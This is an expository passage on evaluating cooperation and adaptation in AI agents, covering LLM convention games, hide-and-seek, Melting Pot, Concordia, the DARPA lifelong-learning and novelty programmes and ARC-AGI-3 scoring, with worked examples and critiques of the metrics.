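A controlled game lacks most of the town's variety, but the tester can repeat it. In *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) studied how a group of agents settles on a shared name for something. In each round, the program pairs agents at random, and both choose a name, such as a letter, from the same list. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they differ. Each agent remembers only its own recent rounds and is not told that it belongs to a group.

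Ashery and colleagues ran groups of 24 to 200 agents, using three versions of Meta's Llama model and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Paired agents each chose a name from a list. Groups repeatedly converged on a single name, although no agent could see the whole group and none was told to reach a common convention. With ten names on the list, two agents choosing at random match one time in ten. A pair that matches by luck has a reason to use the same name again, so a name that gets slightly ahead tends to produce more matches and spread further.

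Ashery and colleagues also compared which names won across many runs of the game. If nothing favoured one name over another, each should win about equally often. Some names won far more often than others, even where agents tested individually showed no preference. They call this collective bias. A single run could not reveal it, because every run produces a winner.

To see how such a bias can arise, suppose the list contains only Q and M, and an agent with no history chooses each half the time. After a failed match, an agent that chose Q switches to M 60% of the time, while an agent that chose M switches to Q only 40% of the time. Each agent in a failed pair therefore has a 60% chance of choosing M in the next round. The group drifts towards M, although every agent's first choice was unbiased.

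In this example, a tester who measured how single agents respond to a failed match could have predicted the group's preference. Whether single agents appear unbiased therefore depends on how thoroughly the tester examines them. Checking only their first choices makes the group effect seem harder to explain than it is. A stronger test would measure an agent's choices after every possible short history, simulate a group from those measurements, and compare the result with the real group.

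Ashery and colleagues then added agents that always used a different name, whatever their partners did. Once this committed minority was large enough, the whole group switched from its convention to the new name. The size required depended on the model and on which name the group had already settled on, so language-model agents have no single tipping point. Small groups also limit how precisely a tester can estimate the required size. In a group of 24, each additional committed agent raises the minority's share by about 4 percentage points, and the tester has to repeat the game at each size to find out how often the group switches.

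## Scoring agents among unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

When agents share a world, each agent's result depends on what the others do. This made the towns in Emergence World hard to compare, and it had already caused problems in an OpenAI experiment in which agents improved by competing with one another. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a simulated arena with movable boxes and ramps. At each time step, the hiders earned a point if no seeker could see any of them and lost a point otherwise. The seekers received the opposite reward. They could not move for the first 40% of each game, which gave the hiders time to prepare.

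### Six strategies and five transfer tests

At first the hiders learnt only to run away and the seekers to chase. After about 25 million games, the hiders were building shelters by pushing boxes together and locking them in place. After another 75 million, the seekers had learnt to climb in over ramps, and 10 million games later the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the arena and locking them there. Baker and colleagues expected this to be the last stage. But after 380 million games in total, the seekers were bringing a box to a locked ramp, climbing onto the box and riding it to the shelter. This worked because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The hiders then learnt to lock every box before they built a shelter.

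These strategies were emergent, since the reward depended on visibility, not on how the agents used boxes or ramps. The reward was an unreliable measure of progress because one team's gain is the other's loss, so it can stay level while both teams improve. The hiders' reward even kept falling after they had learnt to lock the boxes, probably because small teams often ran out of time to lock them all. Elo ratings, which come from chess and predict how often one player beats another, can show that new agents beat old ones, but not whether they have learnt anything new. Counting how far the boxes and ramps moved tracked the stages, but researchers have to design new counts of this kind for every game.

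Baker and colleagues therefore made five tasks with the same objects and gave the agents further training on each. As baselines, they used agents with no earlier training and agents that had trained by exploring, with a reward for reaching situations they had rarely seen.

| Task | What the agent has to do | Result of hide-and-seek training |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Predict how many boxes went to each side after they disappear behind a wall | Slightly worse than exploring |
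| Lock and return | Find a box, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Construction from blueprint | Put boxes on marked sites | Slightly better than both baselines |
| Shelter construction | Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as no earlier training, but slightly slower learning |

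The last result is the most surprising, because the agents had already played hundreds of millions of games that involved building shelters. Baker and colleagues suspect that the agents reused their representations of objects, but that their building skills were too closely tied to the rest of the game to transfer. All the differences were small, and most tasks used only three random seeds. The tests also had each agent act alone, so they could not measure how well it would play with unfamiliar players.

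### A physical setting and a fixed set of partners

Melting Pot, a set of tests from the AI company DeepMind, measures how well agents perform among unfamiliar partners. In *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021) build each scenario from a substrate and a background population. The substrate is the physical setting, with its map, objects and rules. The background population is a set of agents that the testers train and then freeze. The agents under test, called focal agents, can practise in the substrate without limit, but they do not meet the background agents before the test and cannot learn during it.

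In a substrate called Clean Up, seven players eat apples, which stop growing if nobody cleans a nearby river. In one scenario, three focal agents join four background agents that do almost nothing but clean, so the focal agents should just eat. In another, four focal agents have to cope with three background agents that never clean. In a third, four background agents switch between cleaning and eating every 250 steps, and the focal agents do best by cleaning while the others eat.

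DeepMind trained these partners with special rewards, such as a reward for cleaning. When a single reward could not produce the right behaviour, a short script switched between several trained behaviours, so that an agent would clean only if others were cleaning. The testers then checked the candidates over 10 to 30 games.

Leibo and colleagues call a scenario "resident" if focal agents are the majority and "visitor" if they are the minority. They also run a universalisation test, which fills every place with copies of one focal agent to see what happens if everyone behaves the same way.

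The main measure is the focal per-capita return, the average reward of the focal agents:

R = (1/m) × Σ cᵢRᵢ

Here Rᵢ is the expected total reward of player i, cᵢ is 1 for a focal agent and 0 for a background agent, and m is the number of focal agents. If three focal agents earn 10, 20 and 30 and four background agents earn 100 each, the focal per-capita return is 20.

Rewards differ greatly between substrates, so Leibo and colleagues convert each return to a score between 0 and 1:

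score = (R − R_worst) / (R_best − R_worst)

R_worst and R_best are the lowest and highest returns of any agent in that scenario. R_worst usually comes from an agent that acts at random, and R_best from an "exploiter", an agent trained directly on the test scenario. The rules forbid every other agent from training on it.

### Success among copies, failure among strangers

One substrate is based on the stag hunt, a game about trust. Two players do best if both hunt stag, but a player who hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets little, so hare is the safe choice. In DeepMind's version, eight players collect stag or hare tokens and receive a payoff when two of them interact. Leibo and colleagues used the same algorithm, OPRE, to train selfish agents on their own rewards and prosocial agents on the group's average reward. The table gives their returns.

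| Companions | Selfish | Prosocial | Random | Exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agents they trained with | 29.5 | 41.6 | 1.2 | – |
| Seven copies of themselves | 27.2 | 32.1 | 1.3 | – |
| Seven stag players | 34.1 | 16.4 | 2.7 | 65.9 |
| Seven hare players | 26.4 | 2.4 | 1.3 | 54.4 |

The prosocial agents look better in the first two rows. But among hare players, a prosocial agent scores (2.4 − 1.3) / (54.4 − 1.3) = 0.02, barely better than acting at random, while a selfish agent scores 0.47.

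Leibo and colleagues explain that the prosocial agents had learnt only to cooperate, so uncooperative partners could exploit them. This cannot be the full explanation, because the prosocial agent also earned less than half as much as the selfish one when placed with seven stag players, who were ideal partners for a cooperator. Perhaps it had never learnt to seek out interactions, since in training its own payoffs counted no more than anyone else's.

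The selfish agent scored about the same with stag players (0.50) as with hare players (0.47). This could mean that it adapted to its partners, but it may also have collected the same mix of tokens both times. Counting its tokens in each scenario would show which happened.

The example also comes from a single training run for each kind of agent. *Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) used three runs and a revised set of scenarios, and the prosocial agents did best on the stag hunt.

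### What the scores showed, and where they mislead

The first version of Melting Pot had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, and the second has more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Selfish agents did better than prosocial ones overall in both versions, though in Clean Up only prosocial agents learnt to do much better than random. Agents had a lot of room for improvement in most substrates.

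The universalisation test, in which all the players are copies of one agent, revealed a weakness that did not show up in the other scenarios. In a substrate where players keep two chemical cycles running, the selfish OPRE agents earned 238 with their training companions, between 139 and 178 in the four scenarios with background agents, and 1.5 in the universalisation test. The agents had divided the work among themselves, so a group of identical specialists left part of it undone.

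The ranking of algorithms changed completely between the versions. In 2021, V-MPO came first, OPRE second and A3C last. In 2022, A3C, renamed ACB, came first. Agapiou and colleagues think it rose mainly because they had added a component that rescales rewards, which V-MPO already had in 2021. The scenarios and the computing set-up had also changed. A Melting Pot ranking therefore compares complete training set-ups, and a report has to describe them in full.

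The conversion to scores between 0 and 1 can also mislead:

- The best agent in a scenario may be poor. In one scenario of a team game called King of the Hill, the exploiter earned −991, no better than random, while V-MPO earned 628. V-MPO gets the top score there, but nobody knows how much better an agent could do.
- The worst agent may be exceptionally bad. In a game called Coins, the random agent earned so little that every trained agent appeared to do well, although Agapiou and colleagues saw that none had learnt to cooperate.
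- Partners may do most of the work. In one kitchen scenario from 2021, a visitor acting at random earned 248 alongside three competent cooks, compared with 268 for the exploiter and 162 for V-MPO. Agapiou and colleagues saw a random visitor beat all the trained agents in a similar scenario because it stayed out of the cooks' way.

A high score does not mean that an agent is cooperative. One scenario puts a focal agent among seven players who always cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma, where a player gains by betraying a cooperative partner. The focal agent therefore scores well by exploiting them. Selfish OPRE earned 28.2 there, while prosocial OPRE earned 5.5. Leibo and colleagues therefore also propose measuring the background agents' average return and how equally they share it. On average, the background agents earned more with prosocial visitors, which the main score does not measure.

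### The Melting Pot contest

AIcrowd reports that the Cooperative AI Foundation, MIT and Google DeepMind ran a public contest on Melting Pot in 2023. One aim was to build consensus on how to measure cooperation, according to the foundation's *Cooperative AI Contest*. The organisers scored every entry against the range of results from the Melting Pot 2.0 baselines. As *Beyond the high score* (2025) explains, a score above 1 meant that an entry beat the best baseline, and a score below 0 meant that it did worse than the worst. Using fixed baselines is better than using the best and worst agents in each comparison, because a new entry cannot change anyone else's score.

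The *Appendix for the Melting Pot Contest 2023 Report* compares the returns of the top 12 teams' agents with those of their background partners in each substrate. It concludes that the gap between the two supports using other measures of cooperation alongside the average focal return.

A study can use Melting Pot's games without producing Melting Pot scores. *CoDreamer* (2024), which studies agents that communicate, trains and tests them in four of the games but omits the test scenarios and gives all players one shared reward. Its results measure how well agents play with familiar partners, so they cannot be compared with the contest's results.

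### Language-model agents in the Concordia contest

A contest in 2024 applied the same method to language-model agents. In *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025) report that 197 people took part and 25 teams submitted final agents. Concordia is a text-based simulator in which agents describe what they try to do and a program called the Game Master decides what happens. The agents had to agree on a pub with friends, haggle over fruit, organise a strike, negotiate an alliance between villages and play a series of games on a reality show.

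All the agents used the same language model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters. The teams wrote only the code around it, such as its memory and the questions it answered before acting, so no team could win by paying for a better model. The teams practised on public scenarios, and the organisers then tested the agents on 14 new ones.

Smith and colleagues converted the results to a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 and 1 are the lowest and highest results theoretically possible in each scenario. The average was 0.426. A stubborn partner may put the theoretical maximum out of reach, so this average does not mean that the agents achieved 43% of what they could have. A more informative comparison is with the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent", which only five of the 25 entries clearly beat.

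Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. Scores were 10 to 20 percentage points lower in scenarios that called for persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions or discouraging antisocial behaviour. The best agents differed from the baseline mainly in their ability to persuade.

The five highest-rated entries and the baseline then played one another. The table gives their Elo ratings, which are comparable only within a column.

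| Agent | First stage | Final stage |
|---|---|---|
| megamind | 1588 | 1433 |
| fluffyagent | 1577 | 1538 |
| super_agent | 1566 | 1476 |
| cgcal | 1564 | 1561 |
| loss_aversion_agent | 1562 | 1533 |
| rational agent (baseline) | 1477 | 1459 |

Megamind, the winner of the first stage, finished last in the final stage, behind the baseline. Some reshuffling was likely, because only 26 points separated the top five in the first stage. On the usual Elo scale, a 26-point lead implies just a 54% chance of winning. Megamind's fall below the baseline is harder to explain this way, since the first-stage ratings implied a 65% chance that it would beat the baseline. Megamind may have suited the organisers' partners better than it suited other contestants' agents. Smith and colleagues found the same top three in the final stage with several ranking methods, but all the methods used the same games, so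 their agreement does not rule out luck.

Several participants said their agents had scored much higher during practice than in the final test, and Smith and colleagues suspect these participants had tuned their agents to the public scenarios. Gemma 2 also sometimes failed to produce a relevant answer. It is far weaker than the models in Emergence World, so the results are weak evidence of how well current models cooperate.

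### Partners that never learn

Because Melting Pot's partners are fixed, testers can change the focal agents while keeping the rest of the social setting the same. Emergence World's mixed town did not allow this. Every Melting Pot entry also meets the same partners, unlike the teams in the rescue-robot tests. If testers record the seeds and do several training runs, another team can repeat the test and attribute a difference in scores to the focal agents.

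The partners can react within a game. Some background agents in the stag hunt play stag until another player chooses hare, then play hare until the end. But they follow the same rule in the next game, however often an agent has exploited it. In hide-and-seek, most strategies arose in response to something the other team had learnt. If Baker and colleagues had frozen the seekers before they discovered ramps, the hiders' first shelters would have kept working and the test would not have revealed their weakness. Concordia's final stage partly remedies this by placing each agent with agents that other people designed to win, although those agents do not learn from one game to the next either.

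Researchers can also tune agents to a published test set. Agapiou and colleagues allow any method of training as long as nobody trains on the test scenarios, but the scenarios are public, so the rule depends on researchers' honesty. Breaking it can nearly double a score. Among the seven hare players, an A3C agent that trained normally earned 28.6, while the exploiter, which used the same algorithm but trained on that scenario, earned 54.4. Researchers can gain a smaller advantage without breaking the rule by trying many designs and publishing the one with the best test score. New scenarios remove these advantages, but testers then have to rerun the older agents on them to compare old and new results.

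## Measuring recovery from change in two DARPA programmes

Agents in Melting Pot cannot learn during a test, so their scores do not show how well an agent recovers when familiar conditions change. Two programmes funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried to measure such recovery. Lifelong Learning Machines (L2M), which began in 2018, tested systems that keep learning as they move from task to task. SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty) tested agents in familiar settings that changed without warning.

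Both programmes used the same basic design. A tester runs the agent under known conditions, introduces a change and tracks its performance. Plotted over time, the scores form a recovery curve, typically a drop followed by a climb. *Lifelong Learning Metrics* (New, Baker and colleagues, 2022) defines the main features of this curve for L2M. The starting level is the average score over the last 10% of a period of learning. The droop is the fall below that level, and the recovery time is the number of practice episodes the agent needs to get back to it.

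### One pair of curves, two winners

Suppose delivery robot A completes 90 orders out of 100. After a change it completes only 40, then recovers to 80. Robot B drops from 60 to 55, then recovers to 60.

| Measure | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final level | 80 | 60 | A |
| Points regained | 40 | 5 | A |
| Share of the loss regained | 80% | 100% | B |
| Final level minus starting level | −10 | 0 | B |
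| Size of the drop | 50 | 5 | B |

Which robot is "more adaptive" depends on the measure. A firm buying a robot for the new conditions would want A, which completes more orders, but a firm that fears disruption might prefer B, whose performance never fell far below its usual level.

None of these measures shows whether the robots recovered by changing their behaviour, as the definition of adaptivity requires. To find out, the tester needs to compare each robot with a copy whose learning is switched off. If A's copy stays at 40, learning accounts for all 40 points that A regained. If B's copy also returns to 60, perhaps because the disturbance passed, B recovered without adapting.

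### Five measures for systems that keep learning

In L2M, an agent's "lifetime" alternates between learning blocks, in which the agent practises one task, and evaluation blocks, in which the tester switches learning off and tests the agent on all the tasks. The baseline is a single-task expert, an agent that practises only one task.

Suppose an agent learns to drive a car and then to ride a motorcycle, with these evaluation scores:

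| Evaluation | Car | Motorcycle |
|---|---|---|
| Before any learning | 20 | 10 |
| After the car block | 80 | 30 |
| After the motorcycle block | 72 | 70 |

Let P(n, t) be the score on task t in the evaluation after learning block n. Performance maintenance measures whether the agent keeps old skills while it learns new ones:

PM = average of [P(n, t) − P(m, t)]

Here m is the last block in which the agent practised task t, and n is a later block on another task. New and colleagues average these differences within each task and then across tasks. In the example, PM is 72 − 80 = −8, and the negative value indicates forgetting.

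Forward transfer measures how much learning one task helps with another that the agent has not yet practised:

FT = P(n, t) / P(n − 1, t)

The car block raised the motorcycle score from 10 to 30, so FT is 3. Backward transfer (BT) is the same ratio for a task the agent has already practised. The motorcycle block lowered the car score from 80 to 72, so BT is 0.9. Both measures count only the first result for each pair of tasks.

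A ratio is undefined if the earlier score is zero. New and colleagues therefore prefer a contrast, (a − b) / (a + b), where a is the later score and b the earlier one. The contrast is 0.5 for forward transfer and −0.05 for backward transfer. A contrast of 0 means no effect, as a ratio of 1 does.

The other two measures use the single-task expert. Relative performance adds up the scores during practice:

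RP = sum of the agent's scores on task t / sum of the expert's scores on task t

Both sums cover the same number of practice episodes. If the agent averages 60 over 1,000 motorcycle episodes and the expert averages 50, RP is 1.2.

Sample efficiency combines the highest level reached, S, with the number of episodes needed to reach it, N:

SE = (S_agent / S_expert) × (N_expert / N_agent)

New and colleagues take the peak score, S, from a rolling average so that one lucky episode does not determine it. If the agent peaks at 72 after 400 episodes and the expert peaks at 80 after 800, SE is (72/80) × (800/400) = 1.8. Because SE can be well above 1 even when the agent never matches the expert, a report should also give both peaks.

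### Results from five simulators

In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems* (2023), Baker, New and colleagues applied the measures to systems from five research teams. (The lead author, Megan Baker, is not the Baker of the hide-and-seek experiment.) The table gives average results for one version of each system, with transfer as a ratio. A value above the threshold counts as evidence of lifelong learning.

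| System | PM | FT | BT | RP | SE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Household robot finding objects (University of Pennsylvania) | 4.4 | 3.1 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Drone recognising vehicles and traffic signs (Teledyne) | 0.6 | 11.7 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Car and motorcycle driving (HRL) | −0.2 | 10.0 | 1.2 | 2.5 | 10.0 |
| Open-world exploration (Argonne) | −4 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
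| Combat and collecting in the game StarCraft II (SRI) | −3.1 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 16.2 |

Baker and colleagues did not intend to rank the systems, and the forward-transfer (FT) column shows why a ranking would be misleading. FT is a ratio, and New and colleagues recommend rescaling scores to run from 1 to 101 to avoid dividing by numbers near zero. On that scale, an agent that improves from 1 to 11 gets an FT of 11, while one that improves from 50 to 60 gets 1.2. A high FT may therefore mean only that the agent started with almost no skill. Similar tasks also raise FT. Four of SRI's six task versions involved combat with similar rewards, so the team expected high FT even from a system with no special ability to learn across tasks.

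Across 18 configurations of the five systems, forward transfer met its threshold in 13 and performance maintenance in only three. Baker and colleagues attribute the gap to a well-known trade-off between stability (keeping old skills) and plasticity (picking up new ones). Their data give this explanation little support, because the two measures were almost uncorrelated (0.06 on a scale from −1 to 1).

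Part of the gap arises because a configuration passed only if its average was significantly above the threshold. An agent that remembers old tasks perfectly but never improves on them has a PM of exactly 0, so it can never pass. Forgetting was still common. By the published test statistics, PM was clearly below zero in 11 of the other 15 configurations and not clearly above or below zero in the remaining four.

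The measures were more useful for improving a single system. The first version of the Pennsylvania robot had a PM of −60, which alerted the team to severe forgetting. A different learning method raised PM to −14, and further tuning raised it to 4.4. The −60 figure is rough because it appears, from the test statistics, to rest on about four lifetimes, and Baker and colleagues recommend at least 11.

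HRL ran a more careful experiment with its driving agent, using 15 matched lifetimes. The team reduced the strength of the mechanism that protects the agent's existing learning to a tenth. Average PM rose from −2.7 to 0.3 and RP from 1.6 to 2.1, while SE fell from 7.1 to 3.2. The changes in RP and SE were statistically significant, and the change in PM narrowly missed significance at the usual 5% level.

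Weaker protection improved memory, which seems odd. HRL's explanation is that the agent practised each task in short bursts, so strong protection preserved poor early versions of each skill. This is plausible and fits what the team predicted before the experiment, but the experiment did not test it directly. One way to test it would be to protect only skills that had reached a set score.

### A measure of recovery that failed

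New and colleagues also defined a measure called performance recovery, which, unlike the five above, uses recovery time. The tester changes a familiar task several times, records the recovery time after each change and fits a line through the results. Performance recovery is the slope of that line with its sign reversed. If an agent takes 100, 80 and 60 episodes to recover from three changes, the slope is −20 and the score is 20, meaning that the agent recovers 20 episodes faster each time.

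Some systems never got back to their earlier level. New and colleagues set the recovery time in such cases to one episode more than the length of the block. The measure gives the same score to an agent that never recovers and one that starts each block at or above its old level. With blocks of 200 episodes, the first has recovery times of 201, 201 and 201, the second has 0, 0 and 0, and both score 0.

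Learning scores also vary so much from episode to episode that Baker and colleagues found it hard to tell when an agent had recovered. Fitting a trend to these uncertain recovery times magnified the errors. They advise testers to keep formulas simple. The share of changes from which an agent recovers within, say, 200 episodes would be easier to estimate and would distinguish between the two agents above.

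### Hidden changes in Monopoly

SAIL-ON defines a novelty as a situation that violates an assumption, stated or not, in an agent's model of the world. Separate groups created the novelties and built the agents, according to *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* (2023). This kept developers from preparing for a particular change.

A working group sorted novelties into eight levels: objects, agents, actions, relations, interactions, rules, goals and events. Each level had easy, medium and hard grades, according to *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* (2023). *NovPhy* (2023), a set of physical reasoning tests, uses the same hierarchy but with "environments" in place of "rules".

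One evaluation used the board game Monopoly. In *Integrating Planning, Execution and Monitoring in the presence of Open World Novelties*, Gopalakrishnan, Soni and colleagues (2021) report their own agent's results, though an independent evaluator designed the measures and ran the trials. Each trial was 100 games against three baseline agents. The evaluator introduced one novelty partway through each trial and kept it for the remaining games. Class novelties added new kinds of property or action, attribute novelties changed values such as rents, and representation novelties moved properties or changed their colour groups.

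The evaluator scored detection and reaction separately. Detection accuracy is the share of trials in which the agent correctly reported the novelty without raising a false alarm beforehand. This rule stops an agent from scoring well by reporting a novelty in every game. Novelty reaction performance is

NRP = agent's win rate after the change / baseline agent's win rate before the change

The published results give win rates without this division. All figures in the table are percentages.

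| Novelty | Detected | Detected by best competitor | Games won | Games won by best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 76 | 64 |
| Class, easy | 40 | 20 | 71 | 58 |
| Class, medium | 47 | 20 | 65 | 62 |
| Class, hard | 48 | 24 | 29 | 43 |
| Attribute, easy | 90 | 80 | 70 | 62 |
| Attribute, medium | 90 | 90 | 94 | 69 |
| Attribute, hard | 75 | 20 | 62 | 46 |
| Representation, easy | 52 | 3 | 75 | 58 |
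| Representation, medium | 32 | 13 | 78 | 51 |
| Representation, hard | 32 | 20 | 82 | 68 |

Detecting a change and coping with it were different skills. The agent reported only 32% of the hard representation novelties but won 82% of the games. It reported 48% of the hard class novelties but won only 29% of the games. One likely reason is that the agent reads many values, such as rents, directly from the current game state, so it can play by the new values even when it fails to report the novelty correctly.

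In three rows the agent won more games than it had before any change. Its win rate can rise without it playing any better, because the baseline opponents face the same novelty and may be hurt more by it. The win rate also depends on which opponents are in the game. When two copies of the agent played in the same games as a baseline agent, the copies won about 41% and 39%, far below the 76% that one copy won against baseline agents alone.

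NRP divides by the baseline's win rate before the change, so it does not correct for how much harder the novelty makes the game. Suppose a baseline agent in the tested agent's seat would win 25% of games before a hard novelty and 10% after it. A tested agent that wins 29% afterwards has an NRP of 29/25, or about 1.2, but it wins 2.9 times as often as the baseline does after the same change. A tester can calculate this second ratio by replaying the changed games with the same random seeds and a baseline agent in the tested agent's seat.

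The reaction measure would rank the two delivery robots differently from a measure like performance maintenance. If a baseline robot completes 50 orders before the change, the reaction measure is 80/50 = 1.6 for A and 60/50 = 1.2 for B, so A ranks first. A measure like performance maintenance, which subtracts each robot's own earlier score from its final one, gives −10 for A and 0 for B, so B ranks first.

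*Characterizing Novelty in the Military Domain* (2023) combines detection and reaction in a single score for a simulated mission. An agent gets 1 if it destroys the target without friendly casualties, and 0.5 if it leaves the target standing but has no friendly casualties. In the paper, 0.5 represents accurate detection of a novelty followed by a justified decision to abort. But an agent that aborted every mission would also get 0.5 without detecting anything. The paper also describes plans for separate measures, including the average number of instances an agent needs to detect a novelty.

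### Tracking a system's settings

Another group of measures follows changes in a system's settings instead of its performance. Goller and Tomforde (2023), in *A Quantification Approach for Transferability in Lifelike Computing Systems*, consider self-organising systems, whose parts adjust themselves without central control. They treat the mechanism of adaptation as hidden, but the tester must be able to read every part's settings. Their framework includes four measures from earlier work:

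- Configuration stability is based on how much the number of parts with recently changed settings fluctuates.
- Configuration variability is the average spread of the settings after a program has sorted them into clusters.
- Configuration coherence is 1/(1 + v), where v is the variance of the settings, so it equals 1 when all parts have the same settings.
- Parameter utilisation is the share of a setting's possible range that the parts used in a recent period.

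Goller and Tomforde tested the measures on simulated traffic lights that adjust their own timing. Three bridges connected two groups of streets, and 500 commuters crossed them in the morning and returned later. Together, the measures indicated both rush hours, although one version of parameter utilisation did not indicate the morning one. A tester can use the measures to see when a system is adapting in an unusual way, but not whether the adaptation shortens the queues. The tester would have to plot waiting times alongside the measures to see that.

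The same paper proposes a measure of transferability, meaning how easily a system could move to a new environment or goal:

T = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation, over a recent period, between the complexity of the environment and the complexity of the system's settings. Complexity is 4E(1 − E), where E runs from 0 for a completely uniform pattern to 1 for a completely random one. It peaks at 1 when E is 0.5. The idea is that a system that depends little on its present environment should be easier to move. T averaged 0.81 for the traffic lights, 0.43 for a simulated flock of birds and 0.41 for the Game of Life.

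These values are weak evidence of transferability, because Goller and Tomforde did not move any of the systems to a new environment. They chose the traffic lights as an example of a system strongly influenced by its environment, yet the lights got the highest score, which should indicate independence. The formula may miss some of the dependence, because patterns with E at 0.2 and 0.8 have the same complexity, 0.64, although one is nearly uniform and the other nearly random.

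A high T can also mean that a system ignores its surroundings. Traffic lights that changed their timing at random would score close to 1, while lights that followed the traffic closely could score near 0. L2M's forward transfer is more convincing because the tester gives the agent a second task, and it can be measured without access to the system's settings.

### Comparing changes of different difficulty

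With any measure, two recoveries are hard to compare if one change was harder than the other. When Argonne's team ran the same learning method on the same tasks in a second simulator with simpler objects and images, PM rose from −4 to 15 and RP from 1.2 to 5, while forward transfer hardly changed. New and colleagues warn that an easier scenario can raise scores, and they want every result published with a description of its scenario.

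Labels such as "easy" and "hard" do not solve the problem. In Monopoly, class novelties were the only type for which the tested agent's win rate fell steadily as the labelled difficulty increased. For representation novelties, it rose from 75% to 78% and then 82%. The labels were supposed to reflect how hard a novelty is to detect and accommodate, but that depends on the agent. A new board layout may be hard for an agent that has memorised the old one but trivial for one that reads the board each turn.

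*Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains* and *Understanding and Estimating Domain Complexity Across Domains* look for a common way to rate the complexity of whole domains. Such a rating could help testers choose comparable settings, but it would not measure the difficulty of a particular change. StarCraft is more complex than noughts and crosses, yet a change in the colour of a StarCraft unit may be easier to adapt to than a rule that lets a noughts and crosses player move twice.

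A tester could instead measure difficulty by its effect on two reference agents. One is a frozen copy of the tested agent, which shows how much damage the change does without adaptation. The other is an expert trained from scratch under the new conditions, which shows what level is achievable. Recovery can then be scored as

(final level − frozen level) / (expert level − frozen level)

Suppose the frozen copies of delivery robots A and B stay at 40 and 55, and an expert reaches 90 under the new conditions. A scores (80 − 40) / (90 − 40) = 0.8, and B scores (60 − 55) / (90 − 55) = 0.14. B regained everything it had lost, but this closed only a seventh of the gap between its frozen copy and the expert. A negative score would mean that adapting had made performance worse, as it did for some of the simulated delivery vehicles.

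This score also becomes unstable when the frozen copy does nearly as well as the expert. This happens with robust systems, which lose little when conditions change and so have little to regain. Reporting the frozen copy's performance alongside the score would show when this happens. Training an expert for every change takes a lot of computation, and even then the expert may fall short of the best possible result. Baker and colleagues call finding an upper limit for a sequence of tasks a fundamental challenge, because the limit depends on how difficult and how similar the tasks are. They left it out of their study.

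The same approach could work for language-model agents that learn by keeping notes while the model stays the same. To freeze such an agent, a tester could start each task by restoring the notes the agent had before the change. Where no trained expert exists, human players can provide the reference level, as they do in ARC-AGI-3.

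## Measuring adaptation to unfamiliar games with ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 puzzle games that come without instructions. An agent has to play to find out what its controls do, what the rules are and what counts as winning. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs contests for AI researchers, released the test in March 2026 and describes it in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

The test builds on a 2019 proposal by François Chollet, who later co-founded the foundation. He suggested judging intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not by how well it performs a particular task. Playing Go very well after millions of practice games shows that a program is skilled, but not that it could learn another game quickly. ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting the actions an agent needs to complete a game it has never seen.

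### Learning the rules by acting

Each game appears as a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The agent can use up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell, although most games allow only some of these. Nothing moves until the agent acts, so it can take any amount of time to choose an action. The agent learns from the prompt only that this is a game, that the goal is to win and that it should reply with its next action.

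Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play occasionally succeeds (the odds are 1 in 355 in a game called ls20), and later levels combine what the player has learnt so far. The designers avoided words, numbers and familiar symbols, such as green for "go". Players need only basic knowledge, for example that objects persist, collide and fall.

Trial and error can still be effective. In a preview contest in 2025, the winning program was a small neural network that learnt which actions would change the picture, then tried as many of them as it could. It scored 12.58% on three hidden games. ARC Prize wants to measure understanding, so its scoring heavily penalises wasted actions.

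### Scoring one level, then a game

For each completed level, ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* compares the agent's number of actions, a, with a human baseline, h:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

Suppose the human baseline is 20 actions. An agent that takes 25 scores (20/25)² = 0.64, and one that takes 40 scores 0.25. An agent that takes 10 would score 4, which the cap reduces to 1.15. Only actions that affect the game count, so reasoning is free. (The formula printed in the *ARC-AGI-3* paper squares the cap as well, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text also gives 1.15.)

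Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which add up to 15. If an agent scores 1.15, 1.15, 0.64 and 0.25 on the first four levels and never completes the fifth, its game score is

(1 × 1.15 + 2 × 1.15 + 3 × 0.64 + 4 × 0.25) / 15 = 0.42

A game's score also cannot exceed the weighted share of levels the agent completed, here 10/15 or 67%, however efficiently it played them. The total score is the average of all the game scores.

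Very low totals are hard to interpret. In a game with six levels, the first level carries 1/21 of the weight, so an agent that completed only the first level of every such game at the human pace would score 4.8%. The best model at release, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. An agent could get that score by completing the first level at the human pace in about one game out of ten, or by completing it in every game with about three times the baseline number of actions. Reporting the number of levels completed would distinguish these cases.

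### Who the human baseline represents

ARC Prize recruited members of the public in San Francisco and paid them $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they solved. About ten people tried each game, and each person had one attempt. ARC Prize included a game in the test only if at least two people completed all its levels. The paper reports 486 participants, while ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458.

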